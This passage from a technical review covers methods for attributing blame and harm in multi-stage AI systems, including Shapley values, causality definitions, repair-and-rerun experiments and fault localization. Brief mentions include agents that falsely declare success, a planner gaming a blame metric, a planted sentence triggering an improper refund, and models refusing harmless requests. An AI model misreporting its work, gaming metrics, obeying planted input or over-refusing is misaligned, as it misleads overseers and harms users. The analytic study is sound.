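The researchers prove that no rule can have all four properties. The medication assistant example shows why. Suppose the misreading has already happened, so only the planner and executor can prevent harm, and the executor fetches the wrong weight. If the planner has included a dose check with the right limit, only the executor needs correcting. Invariance then requires that the planner get no blame, and efficiency requires that the executor get all of it. If the planner has left out the check, both need correcting, so efficiency and symmetry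 require each to take half. This violates performance monotonicity, because the planner's blame rises from 0 to 1/2 although the patient gets the same overdose either way.

The increase seems right here, because the planner has now made a mistake too. A different example shows why someone might still want performance monotonicity. Suppose the planner replaces the dose check, which catches no overdoses when the weight is wrong, with a pharmacist's spot check that catches one in ten, whatever weight the executor fetches. The result improves, yet the planner's Shapley value rises from 0.05 to 0.45. With the spot check in place, neither stage can improve the result alone, so they split the remaining gap of 0.9 equally. A planner trained to minimise its Shapley blame would therefore keep the dose check.

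Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves on a grid. The overriding agent chose its policy using a model of its partner. This agent should have received the least blame when its model was accurate, but under the Shapley value it did not.

The researchers compare several alternatives. Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have achieved alone, much like a but-for test. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other agents the same weight. Their own rule, average participation, takes the improvement each group could have achieved, splits it equally among the members who matter to it, and averages these shares over all groups. It never assigns more blame than there is, and it satisfies weaker versions of efficiency and performance monotonicity.

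Applied to the original medication case, with the harm counted as 1, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Interpreter | Planner | Executor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 4/21 | 5/7 |

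Marginal contributions add up to the right total in this example only by coincidence. In another simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice, and the researchers varied how many had to choose correctly for the group to succeed. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned too much total blame, because each agent could have fixed the problem alone. When success required two, it assigned none. The Shapley values always added up to the full gap, whereas average participation assigned less total blame as success required more agents.

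The choice among these rules therefore depends on what the blame is for. A company that has to divide a fixed cost needs efficiency. A developer who uses blame as a training signal has more reason to insist on performance monotonicity, even if that leaves some of the harm unassigned.

All the calculations so far also assume that the investigator knows how every stage behaves. In the simulations, using a single best estimate instead usually assigned too much blame to an agent, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This protects agents from unfair blame but leaves more of the harm unexplained. Estimating the quantities for a real system usually requires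 running it again with changes.

### Stages that react to one another

Average performance does not explain a particular accident. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study single runs in which each agent acts on limited information. They argue that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causality goes wrong when one agent's action depends on what another has done.

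In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or wine, and an assassin who sees the choice poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the investigator can hold the assassin's action fixed and move the antidote to the wine. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

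The researchers' definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome if all of them had been different. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run as in the actual one. Otherwise it is only a contingency, a condition under which the others count as causes. In the poisoning case, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the set doesn't include the bodyguard's choice.

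The same issue arises in a composite AI system, where each stage reads what earlier stages produced. The new definition fits the idea that a stage is at fault only if its output was wrong for the input it received, but it can also give an odd result. In the medication case, correcting both the planner's and the executor's faults would have changed the outcome, while correcting either alone would not. If the executor does not receive the dose limit, the two faults remain a joint cause. If it reads the whole plan, including the limit, correcting the planner changes the executor's information. Strictly applied, the definition then makes the planner's fault the cause and the executor's fault only a contingency, even though the dose limit had nothing to do with the executor opening the wrong patient's record.

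Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the measure of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass of water, and would have poisoned it later if he hadn't done so then. Under a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure for agents, this halves the assassin's responsibility, because preventing the death requires two changes. The new measure ignores an agent's own contingencies, so the assassin's responsibility remains 1. It would also stop a software agent from lowering its score by being ready to repeat its mistake. The new measure takes a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, instead of using only the cause that gives the agent the highest score. Any cause in which the agent took no part counts as 0.

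To see how much these changes matter, the researchers simulated a card game in which two agents bid against two opponents for prizes. They analysed 250 games that the agents failed to win, with four to eight cards per player. In the six-card games, the two agents made 12 moves between them. In at least half of those games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted two or more moves as parts of causes even though the agent would have had different information in the changed game, and the but-for definition counted three or more.

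Correcting such problems changed the agents' combined responsibility scores in a single game by at most 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. These maximums show how far the definitions can diverge, not what typically happens. Unlike an accident investigator, the researchers knew every player's policy and all the random factors, and they could search the alternatives exhaustively. Even so, one drawn game with five cards per player produced 19 combinations of causes and contingencies.

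### What the stage should have done instead

Every result so far depends on what the investigator puts in place of the faulty output. In the medication case, the planner's correct alternative was the same plan with the right dose limit. Suppose the investigator decides that a competent planner would also have sent the unusually large order to a pharmacist, who would have stopped it. That plan would have prevented the harm whatever weight the executor fetched. The planner becomes a but-for cause, even though the run itself is the same. Its Shapley value rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and the executor's falls from 1/6 to 0.

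One reply is that the alternative should reflect what is normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argued that structural equations alone cannot capture people's causal judgements and combined them with a theory of defaults. In later versions of this approach, an investigator cannot establish a cause by appealing to a situation less normal than what happened. If the hospital never sent such orders to a pharmacist, the investigator would compare the planner's output only with the correct limit.

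This works best when someone wrote down what the stage was supposed to do. It helps less with a machine-learned component that has no specification, since several outputs may be acceptable and lead to different results. Normal practice can also be bad. If no hospital had a pharmacist review large orders, relying on normal practice would hide the most useful lesson of the accident. An investigator can reduce the problem by stating the alternative used for each stage and repeating the calculation with other reasonable ones. A range of 1/6 to 1/2 for the planner's share is more informative than either number alone.

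### Harm compared with what?

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by comparison. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than a default level of well-being, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The causal condition uses a version of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Someone who decides against giving a friend a set of golf clubs has not harmed the friend, who had no reason to expect them. A diner who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Similarly, a support agent that gives up on a refund harms the customer if the shop owed them the money, but only fails to benefit them if the refund would have been a goodwill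 gesture.

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead. The car's designers allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and Bob is injured, though less severely than if the car had done nothing.

If the default is that Bob arrives uninjured, the car harmed him. The researchers add a category of strict harm, which applies only if the alternative would not have been even worse. If the only alternative was to do nothing, Bob did not suffer strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to hit the fence. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If that option belongs in the model and Bob is right about his driving, he did suffer strict harm. The researchers use the model to show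 exactly where the two sides disagree, without trying to settle the dispute.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action instead of a default level of well-being. The choice of baseline affects how much harm a decision counts as causing. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the first paper, in which a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

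If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues instead take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. They count all 20% as harmed by Treatment 2, since it caused their deaths before the disease could. They also find that Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die after receiving it but whom Treatment 2 would have cured.

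Richens and his co-authors consider Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if no treatment is the baseline, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody.

The choice of baseline also matters for the medication assistant. Suppose the patient would have died without the drug, and the overdose cured the disease but damaged the patient's kidneys. The assistant did no harm compared with no treatment, but it did harm compared with the prescribed 0.5 mg. Only the second comparison gives us any harm to divide among the interpreter, the planner and the executor.

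## Repairing one component and watching the outcome

Investigators can put the but-for test into practice by correcting one component's output and running the rest of the system again. They then don't need equations for how every stage behaves, because the system itself supplies the answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record a failed case, including what each component received and produced.
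2. Replace one component's output with a correct one from a person, a simulator or existing data.
3. Run the later components on the corrected output.
4. Compare the new outcome with the original.

Investigators then repeat the steps for other components and for combinations of them. In the medication case, testing single repairs would never reveal that correcting the dose limit and the patient's weight together prevents the overdose. Three components allow seven sets of repairs (2³ − 1). The 18 models in Baidu's Apollo would allow 262,143, so in large systems investigators can test only some of the sets.

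### An image captioner with three components

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) applied this method to the image captioner that produced the blender caption. Earlier researchers had replaced whole components with people to find the weakest one, but Nushi and her colleagues simulated specific improvements that the system's designers might build.

The captioner has three components. A visual detector lists words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what the image seems to contain and gives each word a confidence score. A language model, which doesn't receive the image as input, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker compares these captions with the image and picks one.

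Paid online workers judged the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Workers also supplied the repairs. For the detector, they looked at each image and added or removed words. For the language model, they worked without the image, as the model does, and marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense. The researchers then removed those captions. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions.

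| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The experiment showed that a better reranker helped more than a better detector, the opposite of what the designers had assumed. The reranker makes the final choice, so a better one can compensate for earlier mistakes as long as the list contains a good caption. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, so reranking alone could not help. Most captions with language mistakes also had other problems, so the small gain from repairing the language model doesn't mean that the model worked well.

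The table therefore ranks possible improvements, not blame for past failures. The ranking also depends on nearly perfect repairs. A person choosing among ten captions may do much better than any reranker the designers could build, so Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the workers' corrections. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850, almost half of it for the language model.

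### Entangled components and repairs that backfire

The blender caption is an example of what the researchers call entanglement, in which the components' mistakes combine so closely that nobody can separate their effects on the final error. The detector gave "blender" a score of only 0.57, and Kästner and colleagues point out that the caption the reranker chose was only 108th on the language model's list. A repair at any of the three stages might have prevented the caption.

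In other cases, repairing one component doesn't help until another improves too. For one image of an unusual scene with a horse, the detector had found the horse and workers corrected the rest of its list, but the language model assigned the scene such a low probability that none of its captions described it. If two repairs work only when made together, the components are entangled, and an investigator who tested only single repairs would wrongly conclude that neither component was at fault.

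A correct repair can even make the result worse. The captioner described a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses as "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained a keyboard and no computer. Removing "computer" from the detector's list and giving the correct words full confidence changed the caption to "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it added a person.

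Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, because better output from one component does not always mean better output from the system. A component can therefore be at fault even if fixing it does not improve the outcome. The detector wrongly listed a computer, but someone who judged the repair only by the caption would have reason to leave that mistake in place.

The effect also appeared in the averages, where correcting the detector's nouns raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1% and correcting its verbs lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. When given the right verbs, the language model sometimes wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office".

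Kästner and colleagues argue that in conventional software with clear specifications, fixing one component may expose a bug in another but should never make the system less correct. Machine-learned components, however, can learn to compensate for the usual mistakes in their input, so perfect input may be unfamiliar to them. Retraining the later components on corrected input can avoid this problem. *OA-WAM* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, reports that success rose from 90.5% to 93.1% when the model was trained and tested with a simulator's exact object positions and orientations instead of estimates. This measures the benefit of better perception in a retrained system, but doesn't establish whether a bad estimate caused a particular failure in the existing one.

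### Errors inherited from earlier modules

Investigators of self-driving software have an advantage that the captioner's designers lacked, because a simulator provides the true position of every object. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used these positions in *MoDitector* to search for simulated collisions caused by one chosen module. They needed a measure of each module's error that would not penalise the module for bad input.

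| Module | What the method compares its output with |
|---|---|
| Perception | The true positions and sizes of objects, with nearby objects counting more |
| Prediction | The path each object really took, shifted by the perception module's error in locating it |
| Planning | The objects and predicted paths the planner received; a plan that hits any of them is an error |
| Control | The position and speed that the planner requested |

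Suppose the perception module places another car one metre too far to the left. The prediction module is working correctly if it forecasts a path one metre to the left of the real one. If the planner then steers into the real car, the planner is not at fault, because its input showed that space as empty.

MoDitector attributes a collision to a module only if no other module made a significant error in the half second before it. In the researchers' trials, 237 of the 363 collisions produced by two older testing tools couldn't be attributed to a single module, typically because several had made errors. The short window can also miss an earlier mistake that had already made the collision unavoidable.

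To check the attributions, Wang and colleagues reran the collisions, replacing the blamed module's output with true values from its first error in the window onward. Using true object positions prevented 89.2% of the collisions blamed on perception, and using true future paths prevented 89.3% of those blamed on prediction. In the rest, the later modules still made unsafe decisions with the better information.

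The repairs for planning and control prevented every collision, but this is much weaker evidence. A planner has many acceptable paths to choose from, so the researchers used immediate braking as the "correct" output. Braking prevents many collisions regardless of what caused them. A more demanding check would also repair the modules that the method had cleared, to see whether the car still crashed.

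An abnormal output can be the right response to an earlier error rather than a fault. For example, a car that detects an obstacle late may be right to brake violently. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore separates source faults from compensating responses, incidental anomalies and effects passed along by other modules. Its method looks for the module that best explains the failure, which need not be the first to behave abnormally.

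### Weighing a perception error by its effect on the plan

Large perception errors are often harmless. When Wang and colleagues randomly resized or shifted the detected objects by up to 50% in runs that had been safe, only 19% of the runs failed. A missed car matters little if it is far away and never comes near the planned path.

Small errors can also cause accidents. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception outputs that would score well on standard tests but still make a simulated car crash. In one left turn, the car crashed even though the perception output missed only one detection out of 390, had an average position error of 6 centimetres, and scored 0.98 out of 1. Such cases may be rare in traffic, since slight random changes to the errors often prevented the crash. But they show that a module can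 cause an accident even when it scores well on its own tests.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, measure a perception error by how much it changes the planner's comparison of possible actions. Their method applies to planners that give each action a utility, a number for how good its result would be, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let A be the best action given the true scene and B an alternative. The effect of the error is

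(perceived utility of A − perceived utility of B) − (true utility of A − true utility of B)

The method calculates this for every alternative and takes the most negative result as the score.

In one example, a car can continue forward or brake hard to a stop. Stopping has a utility of −5. Continuing has a utility of −10 if a traffic cone is within one metre of the car's centre line, and 0 otherwise. The cone is actually two to three metres to the left, so continuing is better by 5. The perception module places it zero to one metre to the left, which makes continuing look worse by 5. The score is −10, and the car brakes unnecessarily. If the module had instead placed the cone two to three metres to the right, the position error would have been five metres instead of two, but the score would have been 0.

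Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes such comparisons "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant". Under this distinction, missing a distant obstacle can be worse than missing a near one. They simulated a car travelling at 14 metres per second that limited its braking for comfort and needed about 30 metres to stop. Missing a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead was worse than missing one at 20 metres, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacle even if it had detected it. The missed detection at 20 metres is therefore not a but-for cause of the collision, although braking would have made the impact less severe.

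A different car, which could brake harder, stopped in about 20 metres. The same perception error can therefore be serious with one planner and irrelevant with another, and Li and Yang warn against comparing scores across planners. Human drivers gave their method some support. Ten drivers judged 258 pairs of situations in which the new score and another measure disagreed about which error was worse. The drivers agreed with the new score 82% of the time when the other measure was a standard detection score, but only 61% of the time when it was based on how far the planned path changed.

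A simpler approach does not need a planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how hard a car would have to brake or steer to avoid a missed object, and how much speed it would lose by braking for an object that isn't there. In two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' chosen thresholds for a critical error. This helps developers decide which errors to examine first, but the researchers caution that it cannot replace tests in which the car reacts to its own mistakes.

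### Giving a robot a perfect plan

If a component still fails when it receives perfect input, the components before it cannot be the only problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *WatchAct* to separate planning from execution in robot manipulation. In their 3,000 simulated tasks, a robot has to act on what a person did in a video, for example by returning objects to their earlier positions. A planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches the video and writes a list of commands to pick up, place, open or close things. A second model, π0.5, turns the commands into arm movements.

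The researchers tested the robot with the planner's commands and, separately, with a correct list of commands. They also simulated perfect execution with a program that assumed every command worked and checked where the objects would end up.

| | Execution by π0.5 | Perfect execution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's plan | 16.3% | 36.8% |
| Correct plan | 21.5% | 100% |

Perfecting the plan alone raises success by 5.2 percentage points, and perfecting the execution alone raises it by 20.5. Repairing the plan alone understates how much planning matters, because a correct plan adds 63.2 points once execution is perfect. Without repairs, 83.7% of attempts fail, and 58 points of that shortfall disappear only when both components are repaired. The Shapley value, which averages over the order of repairs, would assign 34.2 points of the shortfall to planning and 49.5 to execution.

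The two stages also tended to fail on the same tasks. If their failures had been unrelated, the combined system would have succeeded about 8% of the time, half the actual rate. Long tasks are a likely reason. When the correct plan had six commands, π0.5 never completed the task, and another planner, GPT-5.4, produced a working plan 7.2% of the time. Many individual failures are therefore overdetermined, much as in the case of the disabled dose check.

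A smaller trial with a real robot arm supports the simulation results. Over 50 attempts with each source of plans, correct plans raised the success rate from 14% to 26%, so most attempts still failed.

An input that researchers label perfect is not always the best one for the next component. In *Predicted Futures Are Not Enough*, Chuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot's executor target positions from either a planner or a set of designated correct answers. In a task that required standing a peg upright, the robot did better with the planner's targets than in earlier runs with the "correct" ones. The task accepts several upright positions, and some may have been easier to reach than the designated one. The success rate with perfect input is a useful reference, but a system may exceed it with a real component's output.

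### Where agents break the method's conditions

Nushi and colleagues state three conditions for their method. The components must have clear inputs and outputs, people must be able to read and correct what passes between them, and information must not flow in a loop. The WatchAct robot meets all three, since its plan is a readable list that it follows without replanning.

Many agents have no such boundaries. If a single language model interprets, plans and acts, an investigator can rewrite the plan in the trace, but the reasoning behind the old plan remains and may influence the next action. Other systems pass arrays of numbers between components, which people cannot read or correct. Nushi and her co-authors suggest grouping such components into larger units that exchange readable information. This makes repairs possible, but the result identifies only the faulty unit, not the component inside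 it.

Loops are harder to avoid, because an agent normally looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. It may recover from an error, and it is then unclear whether the error should count. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a household robot that replans as it works. They ignored an error if the robot completed the affected part of the task within its next three replanning attempts. Otherwise, they blamed the earliest error that remained unresolved and prevented success.

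By this rule, 21.0% of 81 failed runs were due to planning, 25.9% to navigation and 53.1% to handling objects. The researchers then added aids for all three, including demonstrations for the planner and small corrections to the robot's position, and success rose from 19% to 47%. The improvement suggests they had found real weaknesses, but it does not confirm the label on any particular run. A limit of two or five attempts might have changed some labels.

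An agent's response to an error can matter as much as the error. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined 231 failed runs of another robot agent. In 79% of them, the agent stopped before its simulation time ran out because it had reached its planning limit, given up or wrongly declared success. If a robot drops a cup and then reports that it has finished, a better grip would have saved the run, but reporting the drop correctly and trying again might have saved it too.

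A loop can also turn a minor bias into a serious fault. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a driving planner conventional additional training, which raised its score on individual planned paths from 0.698 to 0.809. When the planner drove in simulation, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covered each complete path, but the car followed only the start of each path before planning again. A small speed error at the start hardly affected the score, but the car repeated it with every plan.

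In principle, an investigator can remove a loop by treating each pass through it as a separate component. An agent run with 40 steps would then have about 1.1 trillion possible sets of repairs. Most of them would make no sense, because after a correction at step 5 the agent may do something different at step 6, leaving no original output to repair. It is more practical to replace a single step and let the agent continue from there, although its later choices may then vary by chance.

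## Locating faults by comparing many runs or by logic

Investigators who can't test every repair must first narrow down the possible causes. Software engineers count how often each part of a program was active when the program failed, and circuit engineers reason from a description of how each part should behave. Neither method requires anyone to read the record of a run and judge what went wrong.

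### Counting which parts go with failure

Spectrum-based fault localization starts from a set of failing and passing runs and a record of which parts each run used. A part is suspicious if failing runs use it often and passing runs seldom do. A common measure is the Ochiai score, which *Isolating Compiler Bugs by Generating Effective Witness Programs with Large Language Models* (2023) uses to find faulty files in a compiler:

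score = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

Here ef is the number of failing runs that used the part, nf is the number of failing runs that did not, and ep is the number of passing runs that used it. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is the geometric mean of the share of failing runs that used the part and the share of runs using the part that failed.

Suppose the medication assistant handles twenty prescriptions and gets ten of them wrong.

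| Part or action | Failing runs | Passing runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter reads the prescription | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Executor looks up the patient by surname | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Planner converts units by hand | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Assistant records a correction from the ward | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The interpreter scores 10/√(10 × 20), or 0.71. The surname search scores 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.80. The search ranks higher, even though two failing runs did not use it, because the interpreter was used just as often in runs where nothing went wrong. The unit conversion appeared in only one run, which failed. Its score is low because a single run is weak evidence.

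The ward's correction gets a perfect score because it comes after every wrong order. The score measures association, so a consequence of the failure can look more suspicious than the cause. An investigator has to set aside anything that happened after the error.

This method cannot distinguish between stages that run every time. The interpreter, planner and executor each took part in all twenty runs, so each scores 0.71. More runs would not help, because the score of a part that is always active equals the square root of the failure rate. The units scored have to be smaller than stages, such as a choice that a stage makes in only some runs, like the executor's surname search.

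A unit can also be a condition that a run breaks. *SemLoc* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary software. A language model proposes conditions that correct code should satisfy, and the tool turns them into checks that run alongside the tests. Failing and passing tests may execute the same lines of code but break different conditions. On 809 real bugs, the tests confirmed two-thirds of the tool's first answers, and 93.6% of the confirmed answers were right. Its first answers were not significantly more accurate overall than those of a language model given the same inputs, but developers knew which of the tool's answers they could trust.

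### Rerunning a failed task twenty times

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts the counting method to multi-agent systems. Its tool, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model then divides each log into short chunks and converts them into triples of agent, action and resulting state. It groups triples with the same meaning, so that two differently worded searches with the same result count as one action. A formula, rather than the model, then identifies the action to blame.

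In one example, a system had to find the volume of a fish bag calculated in a university paper. It searched the web with an imprecise description at step 3, got the wrong results, and made much the same search again at step 21. A language model given the log selected step 11 as the source of the failure, because "Error" and "file not found" appeared there. Comparing reruns of the task pointed to the search instead, since failed runs often repeated the imprecise search and successful runs typically used a better one.

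FAMAS starts from a formula called Kulczynski2, which takes the ordinary average of the two shares in the Ochiai score instead of their geometric mean. It then counts a run in which an action occurs f times as 0.9^(f − 1) instead of 1, which reduces the influence of routine actions that agents repeat in every run. Actions that recur within the failed run under investigation score higher, because an agent stuck on an error tends to repeat it. The score also rises with how regularly an agent performs the action when it is active, so that agents with few turns are not overlooked.

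The bonus is large enough that repetition within the failed run can outweigh the comparison with the other twenty runs. Performing an action twice in the failed run multiplies its score by about 7.6 under the published formula. When the researchers removed the bonus and the discount for repeated actions, the number of correctly identified actions fell from 54 to 43.

The FAMAS evaluation used 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table compares FAMAS with the plain Ochiai score, random guessing, and GPT-4o as a judge model, which reads the trace and identifies the cause of the failure. Each GPT-4o figure is the best result from three prompting methods.

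| Method | Correct agent | Correct step or action |
|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| Ochiai score | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o, given the task's correct answer | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o, without the answer | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| Random guess | 23.7% | 14.4% |

FAMAS was the most accurate method overall, but it still identified the wrong action in about seven in ten cases. The comparison with GPT-4o may also overstate its advantage, because FAMAS identifies a group of equivalent actions, which can cover several steps of a run, whereas GPT-4o, as the judge, had to identify the exact step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results do not show how FAMAS compares with current judges.

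FAMAS's advantage came from long runs. On 58 logs of up to 65 steps from a hand-built system, it identified the right action 41.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best judge. On 126 shorter logs, which offer fewer differences to count, a judge given the correct answer did slightly better than FAMAS, at 25.5% against 23.8%.

FAMAS took 105 minutes on average to attribute one failure, almost all of it spent rerunning the task and processing the logs. With 5 reruns, it found 46 of the 184 faulty actions on average, compared with 54 for 20 reruns. It also has little evidence to use if every rerun fails, because there are no passing runs for comparison. Tarantula, an older formula that depends heavily on passing runs, found only 2.2% of the faulty actions.

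Successful runs can mislead too, because agents often repair their own mistakes. If an agent opens the wrong file, notices and recovers, a simple count treats opening that file as harmless, even though the same error may cause another run to fail. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SkillMorph, a later tool that uses the Ochiai form to improve the written instructions that coding agents follow. A language model examines the steps around each action in a successful run. If the action introduced an error, the tool counts it as evidence of failure even though the run succeeded.

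On a software engineering benchmark, agents succeeded in 92.2% of attempts with SkillMorph's revised instructions and 75.4% with the originals. The best rival method reached 89.4%. These figures measure how much the revisions helped, and a revision can help even if SkillMorph misidentified the action that caused the failure.

### Shrinking the input that causes a failure

Counting relies on existing differences between runs, whereas delta debugging creates differences by removing parts of an input and checking whether the failure remains. According to *DDOR* (2026), programmers first used it to find which change had broken a program that used to work. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes how the computer scientists Zeller and Hildebrandt then developed its standard procedure.

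Suppose a support agent pays an improper refund after reading a customer's 16-sentence message. The procedure splits the message in half and runs the agent on each half. If one half still triggers the refund, the search continues with that half. If neither does, the procedure cuts the message into smaller pieces and tries leaving out one piece at a time. It stops when removing any single remaining sentence prevents the refund. If one planted sentence is responsible, four halvings isolate it.

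The search identifies a piece of the input rather than a stage, but an investigator can also apply it to the information that one stage passes to the next. Zeller extended the technique to chains of cause and effect inside a running program. *DDOR* uses the same search to isolate the words that make a language model refuse a harmless request.

The procedure can identify the wrong piece. *SEDCoT* (2026) warns that if the test records only whether the program fails, the shortened input may fail for a different reason from the original. The test for the support agent should therefore require the same improper refund, not just any error. *SkillReducer* (2026) notes that the procedure also assumes that adding material to a failing input never makes the failure disappear. This does not always hold for language models, because one sentence may cancel the effect of another.

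Random variation between runs can also mislead the procedure. If the planted sentence works only some of the time, the procedure may keep more text than necessary. If the agent sometimes pays improperly without the sentence, one unlucky test can make the procedure discard the real cause. Repeating each test reduces both risks but takes more computation.

### Diagnosis from a description of correct behaviour

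Model-based diagnosis can work from a single run. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave it a general logical form. The investigator needs a list of components, a set of observations, and a system description of what each component does when working normally. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is working, at least one must be faulty.

A *conflict set* is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set, or a contradiction would remain. Reiter also requires the diagnosis to be minimal, meaning no component can be removed from it without leaving some conflict set unrepresented. Mathematicians call such a set a minimal hitting set.

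In the medication case, for example, suppose the hospital's log contains only the dose in the plan and the maximum dose that the check calculated. I, P and E now stand for the interpreter, planner and executor themselves.

- The plan gives a dose of 5 mg, but the prescription was for 0.5 mg. The interpreter read the dose and the planner copied it into the plan, so the two cannot both have worked correctly. The conflict set is {I, P}.
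- The calculated maximum is wrong for this patient. The planner supplied the limit per kilogram and the executor supplied the weight. If the check multiplied correctly, the conflict set is {P, E}.

The planner belongs to both conflict sets, so {P} is a minimal diagnosis. If the planner worked correctly, the interpreter and the executor must both be faulty, so {I, E} is the other. The set {I, P} also covers both conflicts, but it isn't minimal because {P} is enough. {I, E} is larger than {P} but still minimal, because neither of its members covers both conflicts alone.

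The smaller diagnosis is not necessarily more likely either. Suppose the interpreter fails independently on 1% of prescriptions, the executor on 10% and the planner on 0.1%. The planner alone then fails on about 0.09% of prescriptions, while the interpreter and the executor fail together, without the planner, on about 0.10%.

In this case neither diagnosis is complete, because all three stages made errors. If the investigator recovers the interpreter's reading and finds 5 mg, {I} becomes a conflict set by itself, and the diagnoses become {I, P} and {I, E}. The executor's record then proves to contain another patient's weight, which adds the conflict set {E}. Dividing the calculated maximum by that weight gives the planner's limit, which is also wrong, so only {I, P, E} remains. Minimal diagnoses are a starting point for collecting evidence, and an investigator who stops at the simplest one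 may leave a fault in place.

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, built this process into a program for troubleshooting circuits. The program uses each component's probability of failure to choose the measurement that should, on average, leave the least uncertainty.

One of their circuits has three multipliers and two adders. The first adder combines the results of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second combines those of multipliers 2 and 3. Both outputs should be 12, but the first is 10. Multiplier 2 cannot be the only faulty part, because an error there would also have changed the second output. Four minimal diagnoses remain:

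- the first adder;
- multiplier 1;
- multiplier 2 and the second adder;
- multipliers 2 and 3.

In the last two, a second fault hides the effect of the first, so the correct output is also evidence. An investigator who examined only the wrong output would miss that evidence.

The investigator needs to describe only correct behaviour, not every way a part might break. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which deals with sensor networks and computer vision, contrasts this approach with methods that need a model of every fault. The approach is also useful for robots, which often measure the same thing in several ways. Suppose a delivery robot's wheel counter and laser scanner both indicate that it has moved two metres, while its camera indicates half a metre. The conflict sets are {wheel counter, camera} and {laser, camera}, so either the camera is faulty or both the wheel counter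 and the laser are.

However, the wheels may have slipped, in which case the counter correctly recorded turns that did not move the robot. The investigator has to list "the wheels grip the floor" as another assumption that can fail, or the method may blame a working part. De Kleer and Williams treat the absence of short circuits as this kind of assumption.

### Parts that behave differently each time

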